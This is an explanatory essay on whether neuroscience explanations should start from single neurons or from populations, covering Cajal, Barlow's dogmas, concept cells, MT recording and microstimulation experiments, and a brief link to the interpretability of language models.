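# Neurons or Populations: What Should Explain a Brain or an Artificial Neural Network?

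## What do the neuron doctrine and the population doctrine disagree about?

The neuron doctrine and the population doctrine are views in neuroscience that disagree about the unit of explanation, the kind of thing that an explanation of behaviour names first. According to the neuron doctrine, perception and behaviour are explained by the activity and connections of single neurons, the cells that carry the brain's fast electrical signals. According to the population doctrine, the essential unit of neural computation is a population, meaning the joint activity of many neurons. Researchers trying to understand artificial neural networks, the systems behind current language models, face a similar choice.

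### The anatomical claim and the functional claim

"Neuron doctrine" first referred to a claim about anatomy. When the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal began his work, most of his colleagues believed that nervous tissue formed one continuous net through which impulses flowed. The Italian physician Camillo Golgi had published a stain in 1873 that turned a few cells in a slice of tissue black and left the rest clear, so a microscopist could follow a single cell along all its branches. Cajal saw the stain in 1887. Within a year, as DeFelipe recounts in *Cajal and the discovery of the Golgi method* (2025), he was arguing from evidence in the cerebellum of birds that axons, the fibres that carry a cell's output, end freely without merging with other cells.

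Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Camillo Golgi shared a Nobel Prize in 1906 and disagreed in their lectures. Ramón y Cajal (1906), in *The structure and connexions of neurons*, described nerve cells as separate bodies that meet "in contiguity but not in continuity". Golgi (1906), in *The neuron doctrine*, defended a diffuse network to which every nerve cell contributes. From the 1950s on, electron microscopes settled the question in Ramón y Cajal's favour by revealing a gap of 10 to 20 nanometres at the synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next. Some neurons also exchange current directly, through channels that bridge a still narrower gap, but these are still separate cells. Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, describes the anatomical neuron doctrine, that neurons are separate cells, as universally accepted, and nobody in the present dispute denies it.

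Golgi believed that nerve cells were joined in a network, but he also disputed the neuron doctrine's account of how they work. He split the doctrine into three claims: that each neuron develops from one embryonic cell, that it remains one independent cell in the adult, and that it works as a physiological unit. Against the third, he held that nerve cells, "instead of working individually, act together". This view did not depend entirely on his mistaken anatomy, because he allowed that fibres in his network might pass impulses by contact, without fusing. A present-day defender of populations can accept that neurons are separate cells, as Cajal drew them, and still agree with Golgi that they act together.

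*Neurobiological reduction* traces the rise of the functional claim as an experimental programme to the 1950s, when physiologists learned to record from inside single cells. It distinguishes a trivial version, in which neurons implement the mind but psychology keeps its own explanations, from a radical version, in which the properties of neurons explain the mind. Hardcastle (2017), in *Neuron doctrine*, gives a strong formulation, on which understanding the activity of neurons is all one needs to understand the brain. The best-known statement of the claim is the physiologist Horace Barlow's five "dogmas" of 1972.

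Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, define the population doctrine as the belief that the population, not the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation. Yuste (2015), in *From the neuron doctrine to neural networks*, argues for a similar view based on recordings of many neurons at once, in which groups of cells can form physiological units of their own. Many people hold intermediate views. Hardcastle, for example, accepts that the brain also uses patterns averaged across groups of neurons, but still thinks an approximation of the neuron doctrine is a useful guide to research.

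### What physiologists record

A neuron sends signals as spikes, voltage pulses that last about a thousandth of a second and travel down the axon. Its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. Spikes are discrete and irregular, so physiologists average them over repeated trials or smooth them in time. Ebitz and Hayden do both in their worked example, averaging ten trials and blurring each spike with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 25 milliseconds.

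The receptive field of a neuron is the part or feature of the sensory world that activates it. A tuning curve plots the neuron's average response against a stimulus or movement variable, such as the direction in which a spot moves. Both fit the neuron doctrine well. If a feature defines each neuron's function, a brain area should divide into groups of specialized neurons, one group per variable. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes evidence from outside the early sensory areas that conflicted with this expectation. Physiologists found that the firing of motor neurons could vary with the path and speed of a movement, and also with the muscle forces and joint torques that produce it.

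Proponents of the population doctrine usually picture neural activity in a state space, which has one axis per neuron. The firing rates of a hundred neurons at one moment are the coordinates of a single point, and the point traces a path as the rates change. In the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, Ebitz and Hayden report that the point's direction from the origin varies with the object in view, while its distance from the origin predicts how well the animal will remember that object later. The distance depends on all the recorded cells, whichever object each prefers, so someone studying one cell at a time would have had little reason to compute it.

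A basis is the set of axes used to describe the point. In one basis, each axis is a single neuron's rate, but a researcher can rotate the axes so that each new one is a weighted mixture of several neurons' rates. This changes the point's coordinates without moving the point. In the three-neuron example that Ebitz and Hayden plot, two well-chosen new axes preserve 93 per cent of the variation. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether such axes correspond to something in the way the brain works or are merely convenient for the researcher.

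### Information, cause and explanation

"Fundamental unit" can mean at least three things. It can mean the unit that carries information, so that someone who knew its activity could tell what the animal sees or is about to do. It can mean the unit with causal effects, so that changing its activity would change the behaviour. Or it can mean the unit that an explanation should refer to. People often conflate these meanings, although the fundamental unit in one sense may not be the fundamental unit in the others.

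The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the monkey's parietal cortex, is an example. A monkey watches a patch of jittering dots and reports their overall direction with an eye movement. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* reports that firing rates in LIP closely resembled a running total of the evidence, and that their fluctuations correlated strongly with the animal's choices. LIP therefore carries information about the decision, but when the experimenters silenced it with muscimol, a drug that stops local spiking, the choices did not change. This could suggest that LIP has no causal role.

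That conclusion would be premature. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys, and followed the effect trial by trial. At first the animals chose the target on the opposite side less often. In most sessions this bias had nearly gone by the five-hundredth trial, although the silenced neurons had not recovered. Other tissue had taken over, but the experiment could not show which. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". So even the causal question has a different answer depending on whether the effect is measured in the first hundred trials of a session or the last.

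Two signals from the same spot can also carry nearly the same information but differ in their causal role. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) measured local field potentials, which are slow and fast voltage fluctuations that reflect the activity and inputs of many cells. They scored how well each frequency band predicted a monkey's choice, with 0.5 as chance. Before muscimol silenced local spiking, the 70 to 150 hertz band scored 0.521 and the 30 to 70 hertz band scored 0.526. Afterward, the faster band scored 0.501 and the slower band scored 0.521. The slower signal was probably not driving the choice from that spot, since it survived when the local cells could send nothing onward. The loss of the faster signal is weaker evidence that it did drive the choice, because silencing would abolish anything that local spikes produce,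 whether or not it influenced the decision.

*Decoding the Brain* reconstructs why researchers infer that the brain uses the information they can decode from it. If a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the recorded activity and applies a cut-off, can recover some variable, then a single downstream neuron could recover it too, because it also sums weighted inputs. Researchers conclude that the information is in a format the brain can use, and that the activity probably represents it. But this doesn't show that any neuron does recover the variable. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* objects that experimenters measure what they themselves can extract, when they should be asking what the rest of the brain extracts. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* points out that a powerful enough decoder might classify photographs from retinal activity alone, but nobody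 would infer that the retina's main purpose is to classify photographs.

Knowing what causes a behavior can still leave it unexplained. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* tests neuroscience's lesion method on a chip that engineers already understand. The experimenters removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of several video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped every game. Some of the rest stopped only one game, because they perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that one game needs and another happens not to. Calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would explain almost nothing about how the chip runs Donkey Kong, even though the game does fail without it. According to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, interventions on artificial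 networks can also tie part of a network to a function that it does not have.

No single experiment answers the question about explanation, because people disagree about what would count as an explanation. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* distinguishes a strong view from a weak one. On the strong view, paths through state space are full explanations, and the search for specific parts loses most of its importance. On the weak view, these paths are useful summaries that help researchers find the mechanism. David Barack and John Krakauer call explanation by specific neurons and their connections Sherringtonian, and explanation by spaces of population activity Hopfieldian.

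### Two neurons and two variables

As a toy example of the disagreement, suppose two things matter to an animal, such as an insect's speed (*a*) and its distance to the right of centre (*b*). One neuron fires at *a* + *b* spikes per second and another at *a* − *b*, with *a* always large enough to keep both rates above zero.

| *a* | *b* | Neuron 1 (*a* + *b*) | Neuron 2 (*a* − *b*) | Sum (2*a*) | Difference (2*b*) |
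|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 10 |
| 15 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 | −5 | 15 | 25 | 40 | −10 |

Neuron 1 fires at 25 in the first two rows although the speed differs, and at different rates in the first and third rows although the speed is the same. Each neuron's rate depends on both *a* and *b*, but their sum depends only on *a*, since (*a* + *b*) + (*a* − *b*) = 2*a*, and their difference depends only on *b*. In the state space, the two variables lie along the diagonals, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each variable its own coordinate.

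Tuning curves would hide some of this. If an experimenter varied *a* while *b* varied randomly around zero, the effects of *b* would average out, and both neurons would show linear tuning to *a*. Each curve would accurately describe the neuron's average response but would be a poor guide to what its firing rate means on any one occasion.

A defender of the population doctrine finds the rotated description of the pair more natural. Speed is a direction in the cells' joint activity, and the mixtures *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* are what one sees by looking at each cell separately. A defender of the neuron doctrine can accept the arithmetic and reply that nothing here goes beyond single cells. Each neuron has a definite response, and a third neuron that received both inputs with a weight of one half would fire at exactly *a*. On this view, that third cell and its two synapses would explain how the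 animal judges speed, and the diagonal is only part of the researcher's description until some cell computes the sum.

The wiring matters to the causal question too. If the third neuron exists and someone silences neuron 2, the third neuron fires at (*a* + *b*)/2, and the animal's judgements of speed shift with the insect's position. If it does not exist, and everything downstream receives input only from neuron 1, an experimenter can still decode *a* perfectly from the pair, but behaviour will depend on *a* + *b*, not on *a* alone. Recordings of the pair would look the same in both cases. The example is also an easy case, because two neurons have only two variables to carry. A network may store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, and then no rotation gives every feature its own axis.

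### The parts of an artificial network

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a nonlinear function, such as one that outputs zero for any negative total. It is a very rough model of a living neuron, which Fitch estimates has about the processing capacity of an entire artificial network of the 1990s. Artificial neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. For a given input, the outputs of one layer form a list of numbers called the activation vector. Like a set of firing rates, this vector is a point in a state space. In an artificial network, unlike in a brain, researchers can read every number exactly and change any of them.

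Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer uses attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) to compute updates from these vectors, which are then added back in. An attention head copies information between tokens by taking a weighted mixture of what other tokens' vectors contain, with larger weights for tokens more relevant to the current token. An MLP processes each token's vector separately through a wide row of artificial neurons, which are usually what people mean by the neurons of a language model. Many of these neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things.

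Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how artificial neural networks compute by studying their internal parts, drew openly on neuroscience from the start. The Transmitter quotes a 2020 proposal by Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and his colleagues to trace every neuron and its connections. The neuron is one possible unit of explanation. Another is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activity that need not correspond to any single neuron. A third is the circuit, a set of connected neurons or features that together produce a behaviour. Other researchers look first at the geometry of the activity as a whole, including the shapes that activation vectors form and how those vectors move from layer to layer and token to token.

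## What did recording from single neurons show, and what did Barlow conclude?

The functional neuron doctrine grew out of experiments in which a physiologist isolates the spikes of one cell and looks for whatever makes it fire most. Edgar Adrian, a physiologist at Cambridge, began recording from single nerve fibres in the 1920s. He and Yngve Zotterman cut down a nerve from a frog's muscle until only one sensory fibre was still active, and found that a heavier load on the muscle made the spikes more frequent but no larger. If all the spikes look the same, what they signal must depend largely on which fibre carries them. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, describes Adrian and Matthews's 1927 recordings from the optic nerve of the conger eel as probably the first single-cell example of this kind of "labelled line". Spikes in a given fibre signalled light on one part of the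 eel's retina.

### From spots of light to hands and faces

Horace Barlow began recording from the frog's ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina, as Adrian's research student. He varied the size of a spot of light and found that a cell became less sensitive once the spot spread past the centre of its receptive field, because light in the surrounding region inhibited it. Some cells responded best to a small moving object, and in 1953 Barlow suggested that these were the frog's "fly detectors". He told Husbands, in *An Interview with Horace Barlow*, that he took the idea from the ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who thought that crude discriminations early in the sensory pathway might explain an animal's simpler reactions. But he had recorded from retinas, not from frogs catching flies, and saw no practical way to follow up the suggestion. Mollon (1977) notes in *Neural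 Analysis* that physiologists later found cells with similar properties in many other vertebrates, including primates.

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported five classes of ganglion cell in the frog, each responding to a different pattern in space and time. Some fired for movement in one direction but not the other. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, admits that he hardly believed this at first. He had once looked for directional cells himself, because he had read that each of a frog's eyes drives tracking movements in one direction only. A few cells seemed to favour a direction, but usually not the one his hypothesis required, so he dropped the hypothesis and paid the cells little attention. Finding directional cells in the rabbit with Richard Hill in 1963 convinced him. A rabbit cell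 that he and William Levick studied kept its preferred direction when they changed the background brightness, and even when they replaced a bright spot with a dark one. Barlow called the pattern that makes a cell fire its trigger feature.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of the cat and found cells that fired for bars and edges at a particular angle. The cells they called simple also needed the bar to be in a particular place, while complex cells fired for a bar at the right angle anywhere in their receptive field. One complex cell that Mollon illustrates had a field three degrees across. A horizontal slit of light affected it at any height in the field, but a rectangle of light covering the whole upper or lower half had no effect.

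Hubel and Wiesel also proposed how the cells might get these properties. Cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the cortex, have roughly round receptive fields. A simple cell that adds up signals from several of these cells, with fields lying in a row, will fire best for a bar along that row. A complex cell that adds up signals from simple cells with the same preferred angle but different positions will fire for the bar wherever it falls. Barlow observed that summation works roughly like a logical "and" in the simple cell, which needs the whole bar, but like an "or" in the complex cell. By 1977 Mollon thought the scheme was probably wrong, at least in detail. Complex cells seemed to receive direct input from the geniculate nucleus, and in one sample some of them responded sooner than any simple cell. Hubel and Wiesel's measurements of the cells' tuning still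 held, but they weren't enough to show how the cells were wired.

Charles Gross and his colleagues recorded much further along the visual pathway, in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex. In 1972 they described a cell that fired best for a cut-out silhouette of a monkey's hand, and they found other cells that fired selectively for faces. Gross thinks his group was probably primed to notice them because he had reviewed a book by the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski, who predicted in 1967 that single "gnostic" neurons would respond to such things as faces, hands and emotional expressions. Other laboratories began replicating the face-cell findings about ten years later.

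### Barlow's five dogmas

In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow drew this work together in five claims, which he called dogmas but also speculative. The first is that behaviour depends on the organised interactions of cells, so to explain it one should study those interactions and not anything larger or smaller. In a fuller version quoted in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, he held that an account of what a single cell transmits to others, and how it responds to what they transmit, is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system".

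Barlow's evidence for this included the trigger features and the reliability of single cells. Many physiologists had thought that neurons were too erratic to matter individually. *Sense and the Single Neuron* (Parker and Newsome, 1998) describes how Barlow and his colleagues counted the spikes of cat ganglion cells over 200 milliseconds, with and without a very faint flash. Most of the variation in the counts came from the random arrival of photons and from spontaneous events in the light receptors that mimic photons. The later stages of the retina added little noise. This is a good reason to take single neurons seriously, but it does not show that a description of every cell would be enough. The vision scientist David Marr agreed with Barlow that nothing else in the brain is watching what the cells do, but he objected that the dogma leaves out what he called the computational theory, an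 account of what problem the system is solving and why.

Barlow's second dogma holds that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with the fewest possible active neurons. He based this on the observation that cells seemed to become more selective at each stage. A receptor responds to almost any light that reaches it, while a cortical cell may need a bar of the right length at the right angle, so most cortical cells should be nearly silent at any moment. He later told Husbands that this was how the cortex had appeared at the time. Researchers now call such an arrangement sparse coding, and it is the forerunner of the feature dictionaries used on artificial networks.

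According to the third dogma, experience as well as development matches trigger features to redundant patterns in the world, those whose parts tend to occur together, like the points along an edge. Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper reported in 1970 that kittens raised among stripes of one orientation had few cortical cells tuned to the orientation they had not seen. If that is right, experience can change tuning, but it is still an open question whether experience matches tuning to the statistics of ordinary scenes.

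Barlow's fourth dogma, the boldest, is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons, each representing something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Nobody had recorded from such a set of neurons during a perception. Mollon describes this kind of claim as extending the hierarchy that Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for early vision well beyond their findings. The hand and face cells made the extension look more plausible.

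According to the fifth dogma, the faster such a neuron fires, the more certain the presence of its trigger feature. Barlow had worked this out in 1969 for an idealised cell whose trigger feature is an increase in light. He started from the null hypothesis that the light had not increased, calculated the probability of the observed number of photons under that hypothesis, and took the negative logarithm of this probability as the cell's output.

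For example, suppose the cell has adapted to an average of 10 photons per unit of time. By chance, 15 or more will arrive about 8 per cent of the time, and 20 or more about 0.35 per cent. Using base-10 logarithms, the cell's output is therefore 1.1 for 15 photons and 2.5 for 20. If the average is 100, 150 or more will arrive by chance only about twice in a million, so the same 50 per cent increase now gives an output of 5.7. The real cat ganglion cells that Barlow and Levick recorded behaved somewhat like this. Their response curves also became steeper in brighter light, although they levelled off at around 100 spikes per second.

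The resemblance is suggestive, but many other mechanisms could produce a curve that steepens and then flattens. The calculation also differs from the dogma. It measures how surprising the photons would be if the light had not changed, whereas the probability that the light has changed also depends on how likely a change was beforehand. Barlow knew this, and assigned the weighing of prior probabilities to something other than the sensory neurons.

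### Cardinal cells and grandmother cells

The fourth dogma is easily confused with, but differs from, the idea of a grandmother cell, a neuron that fires only for one complex, meaningful thing, such as one's grandmother. Lettvin invented the term around 1969 for his students at MIT. In his story, which Gross reprints, a neurosurgeon finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether in the flesh, stuffed, upside down or in caricature. He removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel, and then moves on to grandmother cells. After the operation, Portnoy still understands the word "mother" and remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but he does not know who cooked them.

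So even in the original joke there were thousands of these cells. A grandmother cell responds to the whole person and to nothing else, and the others are duplicates of it. Barlow thought that a percept has too many aspects for one cell to represent. He proposed that a small number of different cells represent it together, much as words make up a sentence. The psychologist William James had imagined consciousness being attached to a "pontifical" cell. Barlow called his cells "cardinal" cells in reference to it, since cardinals rank below popes and are more numerous.

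In a population code, at the other extreme, each cell responds to many things to different degrees, and only the pattern across the cells identifies the grandmother. Each of Barlow's cardinal cells still has its own meaning, so someone who found them could explain a perception by listing the active ones and what each stands for.

Mollon raises a difficulty for any such list. Cells high in a hierarchy gain generality by discarding information, such as position. Yet someone watching a busy road can report that the Volkswagen is yellow and moving slowly while the Citroën is silver and moving fast. Single cells for yellow Volkswagens moving left would not solve this, because they would not explain how we recognise a Volkswagen of any colour. If separate cells stand for the makes, colours and speeds, a list of the active cells is the same whichever car is yellow. Mollon directs this argument at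 Konorski's gnostic units, but cardinal cells seem to have the same problem unless some stand for combinations or something else records which cells belong together.

Most face cells are not grandmother cells by a strict standard. According to Gross, even the most selective usually also fire, though more weakly, for several other faces, and they differ in which aspects of a face affect them. He concludes that they probably work as ensembles whose members are unusually specialised because telling faces apart is important to a monkey and difficult. Physiologists had found little good evidence of similar cells for fruit or branches, but training can give monkeys cells that are highly specific to arbitrary objects.

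The most selective cells on record come from people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. By 2001, Gabriel Kreiman and colleagues had found cells in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, that responded selectively to categories of picture, and some that responded to individual faces. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported on 993 units, each a single neuron or a small cluster, from eight patients. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of the 132 responded to different pictures of the same person, place, animal or object. One fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells.

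Concept cells are probably not grandmother cells, although they resemble them. Experimenters can show only about a hundred pictures in a session, so if each neuron responded to just one of the many thousands of things a person knows, they would almost never find a picture that activated it. In 2006 Stephen Waydo, Quian Quiroga and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate that a given picture activates well under 1 per cent of the neurons in the region. Since the region has about a billion neurons, that would still be millions of cells, each responding to dozens of things. These numbers fit a sparse code like the one Barlow had in mind, although millions is a lot for "a small selection".

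### One neuron against a whole monkey

Barlow's doctrine also requires single neurons to be accurate enough to support an animal's judgements. To test this, physiologists had to measure the neuron and the animal on the same scale. Parker and Newsome describe an early success from Vernon Mountcastle's laboratory, which compared how well people and monkeys could feel a vibration with the responses of single touch fibres. One type of fibre is most sensitive to slow vibrations and another to fast ones. At each frequency, people and monkeys could detect vibrations about as weak as those the most sensitive fibres could detect. Such results led to the lower envelope principle. In Barlow's 1995 version, the class of neuron most sensitive to a stimulus sets the threshold for perceiving it, and the many less sensitive neurons make little difference.

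Most early comparisons used neurons and observers tested at different times and under different conditions, and often from different species. In *Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision*, Newsome, Britten and Movshon (1989) measured both at once while a monkey did the same kind of moving-dot task as in the LIP experiments. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), a part of visual cortex where most cells are tuned to the direction of motion, and reported that most of the neurons were at least as sensitive and reliable as the monkey.

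*The Analysis of Visual Motion* (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account, covering 216 neurons in three monkeys. For each neuron, the experimenters found its receptive field and its preferred direction and speed, then fitted the display to them. The monkey watched the dots for two seconds. A percentage of the dots, called the correlation, moved together in either the neuron's preferred direction or the opposite one, and the rest appeared at random. The psychometric curve plots the monkey's percentage of correct answers at each correlation.

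The experimenters constructed a matching curve for the neuron, called a neurometric curve, by sorting its spike counts according to whether the motion was in its preferred direction or the opposite one. Suppose one count is drawn at random from each group, and the larger is guessed to come from the preferred direction. The neuron's score at a given correlation is the proportion of such guesses that would be right, with ties counting as half. This equals the area under an ROC curve, which shows how often each group's counts exceed every possible cut-off. For one neuron, the score was 51 per cent, about chance, when 0.8 per cent of the dots moved together, and 99 per cent when 12.8 per cent did.

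Britten and colleagues fitted both curves with the same function:

*p* = 1 − 0.5 exp[−(*c*/*α*)ᵝ]

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer and *c* is the correlation. When *c* is zero, *p* is 0.5. When *c* equals *α*, the threshold, *p* is 1 − 0.5/*e*, or about 0.82. The exponent *β* sets how steeply the curve rises. For the same neuron, *α* was 4.4 per cent and *β* was 1.30. For the monkey on the same trials, they were 6.1 per cent and 1.17. Most pairs were about this close, but one neuron had a threshold of 4.7 per cent when the monkey's was 13.0, and another had a threshold of 27.0 per cent when the monkey's was 3.1.

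The experiment favoured the neurons, because the display was adjusted to suit each one in turn, and the monkeys needed four to six months of training to cope with the changes. The scoring method also in effect gave each neuron an otherwise identical partner tuned to the opposite direction. Even so, the experiment shows that a single cortical cell can carry enough information for a fine judgement, much as Barlow would have expected. The result fits less well with the strictest form of the lower envelope principle. If the best neuron set the monkey's threshold, no neuron should do much better than the monkey, but some clearly did.

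The close match is also puzzling, because averaging a hundred equally good neurons with independent noise would reduce the noise tenfold, and a monkey that did this should easily outperform any one of them. Britten and colleagues suggest that the monkey either uses only a few neurons or uses many whose noise is partly shared, so averaging cannot remove the shared part. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* reports that measured correlations of 0.15 to 0.18 between neurons raise the estimated number of neurons the monkey uses to between 50 and 100.

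### Barlow's second thoughts

Recordings from MT were also evidence against Barlow's second dogma. When Husbands interviewed him in 2006, Barlow said that the dogmas as a whole had stood up "reasonably well", but that he had probably held on too long to an extreme version of sparse coding. He had changed his mind because of recordings from awake monkeys, particularly from MT, where neurons fire much faster than elsewhere even without a special stimulus. These recordings made it hard to believe that the brain's average firing rate was as low as his theory required.

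Barlow had also become interested in what happens inside a neuron. The bacterium *E. coli* makes all of its decisions with chemical networks, in a body about the size of one of the terminals through which a cortical neuron sends signals. He wondered what a whole neuron might be able to do if so much can happen in a space that small. This was a bigger departure than he made it sound, because the first dogma was that physiologists should study interactions between cells and not anything more microscopic.

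### What selectivity cannot show

Even the claim that a cell is selective for hands or faces depends on which stimuli the experimenter tried, because there may always be an untried stimulus that would make the cell fire more strongly. Mollon gives the example of the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys, where a 1971 study reported that some cells responded to only one class of the monkeys' calls. A more thorough study two years later found that a given cell would usually respond to more than one. Mollon also points out that the hand silhouette used by Gross and his colleagues closely resembled the striped gratings that later proved very effective at driving cells in the primary visual areas.

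A neuron's selectivity, like decodable information, may be real and still be of no use to the animal. Parker and Newsome list seven conditions that a set of neurons should ideally meet before anyone concludes that it contributes to perception. The neurons should respond differently to the stimuli in the task. Their responses should be reliable enough to account for the animal's accuracy, should be measured in a way that allows a direct comparison with it, and should not depend on which movement the animal uses to answer. When the stimulus stays the same, chance fluctuations in firing should predict the animal's report. Interfering with the neurons should change what the animal perceives, and removing them should cause at least a slight or temporary deficit. The neurometric curve tests whether the neurons can account for the animal's accuracy, so for evidence that MT contributes to the monkey's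 judgement, Britten and colleagues had to rely on separate experiments, in which damaging the area or stimulating it electrically changed the monkey's answers.

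## Can stimulating one neuron, or a few, change behaviour?

To find out whether an animal uses a neuron's spikes, an experimenter has to change them and see whether the behaviour changes. Since 1990 physiologists have done this with smaller and smaller groups of cells, from perhaps a few hundred around the tip of an electrode down to one cell at a time. In the mammalian cortex a single cell can affect what an animal does, but usually only slightly.

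### Clusters of cells around an electrode

Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome stimulated MT while monkeys did the moving-dot task, using a procedure described in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990). MT suits this experiment because a small current there excites neighbouring cells, which mostly prefer similar directions. The experimenters looked for places where the preferred direction stayed the same over at least 150 micrometres of the electrode's path, and put the dots in those cells' receptive field. On a random half of the trials, they passed a 10-microampere current while the dots were visible. A current of this size directly excites cells within about 85 micrometres of the electrode's tip. At the density of neurons in rat cortex, a sphere of that radius would hold about 200 cells, but nobody counted them, and the current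 may also have affected others through synapses.

The experimenters tested 62 sites in three monkeys. Stimulation significantly changed the monkey's answers at 30 of them, and at 29 of those the monkey chose the cells' preferred direction more often. In one experiment, stimulation shifted the answers as far as an extra 7.7 per cent of dots moving in the preferred direction would have. In another, the equivalent was 20.1 per cent. Both figures are larger than the 6.1 per cent threshold of the monkey in the earlier recording example.

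Several controls suggest that the current changed the signal about motion. On one electrode track, two sites 250 micrometres apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating them biased the monkey in opposite directions. When the dots appeared outside the stimulated cells' receptive field, the effect mostly or entirely disappeared. The monkeys answered with eye movements, but the movement that meant "preferred direction" differed from site to site, so the current was probably not just triggering a particular movement. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, report that a current of 80 microamperes abolished the bias and made the monkeys less accurate overall, probably because the stronger current spread to cells with other preferences.

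In 2006 Seyed-Reza Afraz, Roozbeh Kiani and Hossein Esteky did a similar experiment in the inferotemporal cortex, where Gross had found face cells. Their monkeys judged whether noisy pictures showed faces. Stimulating a cluster of face-selective cells made the monkeys answer "face" more often, and the effect was stronger where the cells were more face-selective.

Stimulating selective cells does not always have this effect. Cicmil and Krug describe an experiment by Takanori Uka and Gregory DeAngelis on MT neurons that respond to differences between the two eyes' images, which are a cue to depth. Stimulating these neurons biased monkeys when they judged large differences in depth in a noisy display, but not when they compared the depth of a patch with that of its surround, although some of the neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' accuracy. Uka and DeAngelis suggest that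 most MT neurons signal depth relative to the point the animal is looking at, which is of little use for comparing a patch with its surround.

### Choosing the cells with light

An electrode excites whatever is near it, whereas optogenetics lets experimenters give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive channel, so that light makes those cells fire. Huber, Petreanu and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse optical microstimulation in barrel cortex drives learned behaviour*, put such a channel into a small fraction of the upper-layer cells in the mouse's barrel cortex, the region that receives signals from the whiskers. Freely moving mice learned to report flashes of light to this region. They could detect a single spike in each of about 300 neurons, or five spikes in each of about 60. These counts came from examining the brain tissue afterward and could be off by a wide margin.

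Two-photon stimulation lets experimenters target individual cells. The light-sensitive channel opens only where infrared light is concentrated enough for a molecule to absorb two photons almost at once, which confines the effect to a small spot. *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation* describes the most common arrangement, in which a hologram splits the beam into one spot per target cell and each spot spirals over the cell body. A second laser images a protein that brightens when calcium enters an active cell, so experimenters can see which cells respond.

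Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, used this method to find the smallest number of cells a mouse could detect. They first taught mice to lick for sugar water when light activated a large part of the barrel cortex, then dimmed the light and moved on to groups of 200 chosen cells. Finally, they mixed trials with 200 targets and trials with fewer, down to five. They also included catch trials with no stimulation to measure how often the mice licked anyway. On average, only about half the targets responded, so the experimenters counted the cells that responded.

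In six mice, detection rose steeply with the number of active cells. It reached 10% of its range at about 14 cells, 50% at about 22 and 90% at about 37. Near the middle of the curve, each additional cell raised the probability of a lick by about 0.05. Each cell fired about ten extra spikes, so the 14-cell threshold amounted to roughly 140 spikes, compared with about 300 in the experiment by Huber and colleagues. The true number of active cells may be somewhat higher, because light aimed at one neuron can also activate its neighbours, as Triplett, Bäumler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fast photostimulus optimization for holographic control of neural ensemble activity in vivo*.

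The mice in that experiment only had to notice that something had happened. In other experiments, the choice of cells mattered. In 2019, Luis Carrillo-Reid, Rafael Yuste and colleagues reported on mice that licked when they saw one striped pattern and not when they saw another. The experimenters looked for ensembles, groups of cells that tend to be active together. *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior* describes the method, which turns each moment of a recording into a list of active and silent cells, then uses clustering to group similar lists. Some cells in an ensemble could activate the rest. Stimulating just two such cells from the ensemble for the rewarded pattern improved the mice's performance, and could make them lick with no pattern on the screen. Stimulating unselective cells made performance worse.

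Marshel, Kim and colleagues trained mice to tell apart stripes at two orientations (*Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, 2019). Stimulating cells tuned to one orientation made the mice respond as if they had seen it. Once the experimenters stimulated enough of these cells, many others with the same tuning began to fire. Smaller groups in layer 5, which sends much of the cortex's output, worked as well as larger groups in layers 2 and 3.

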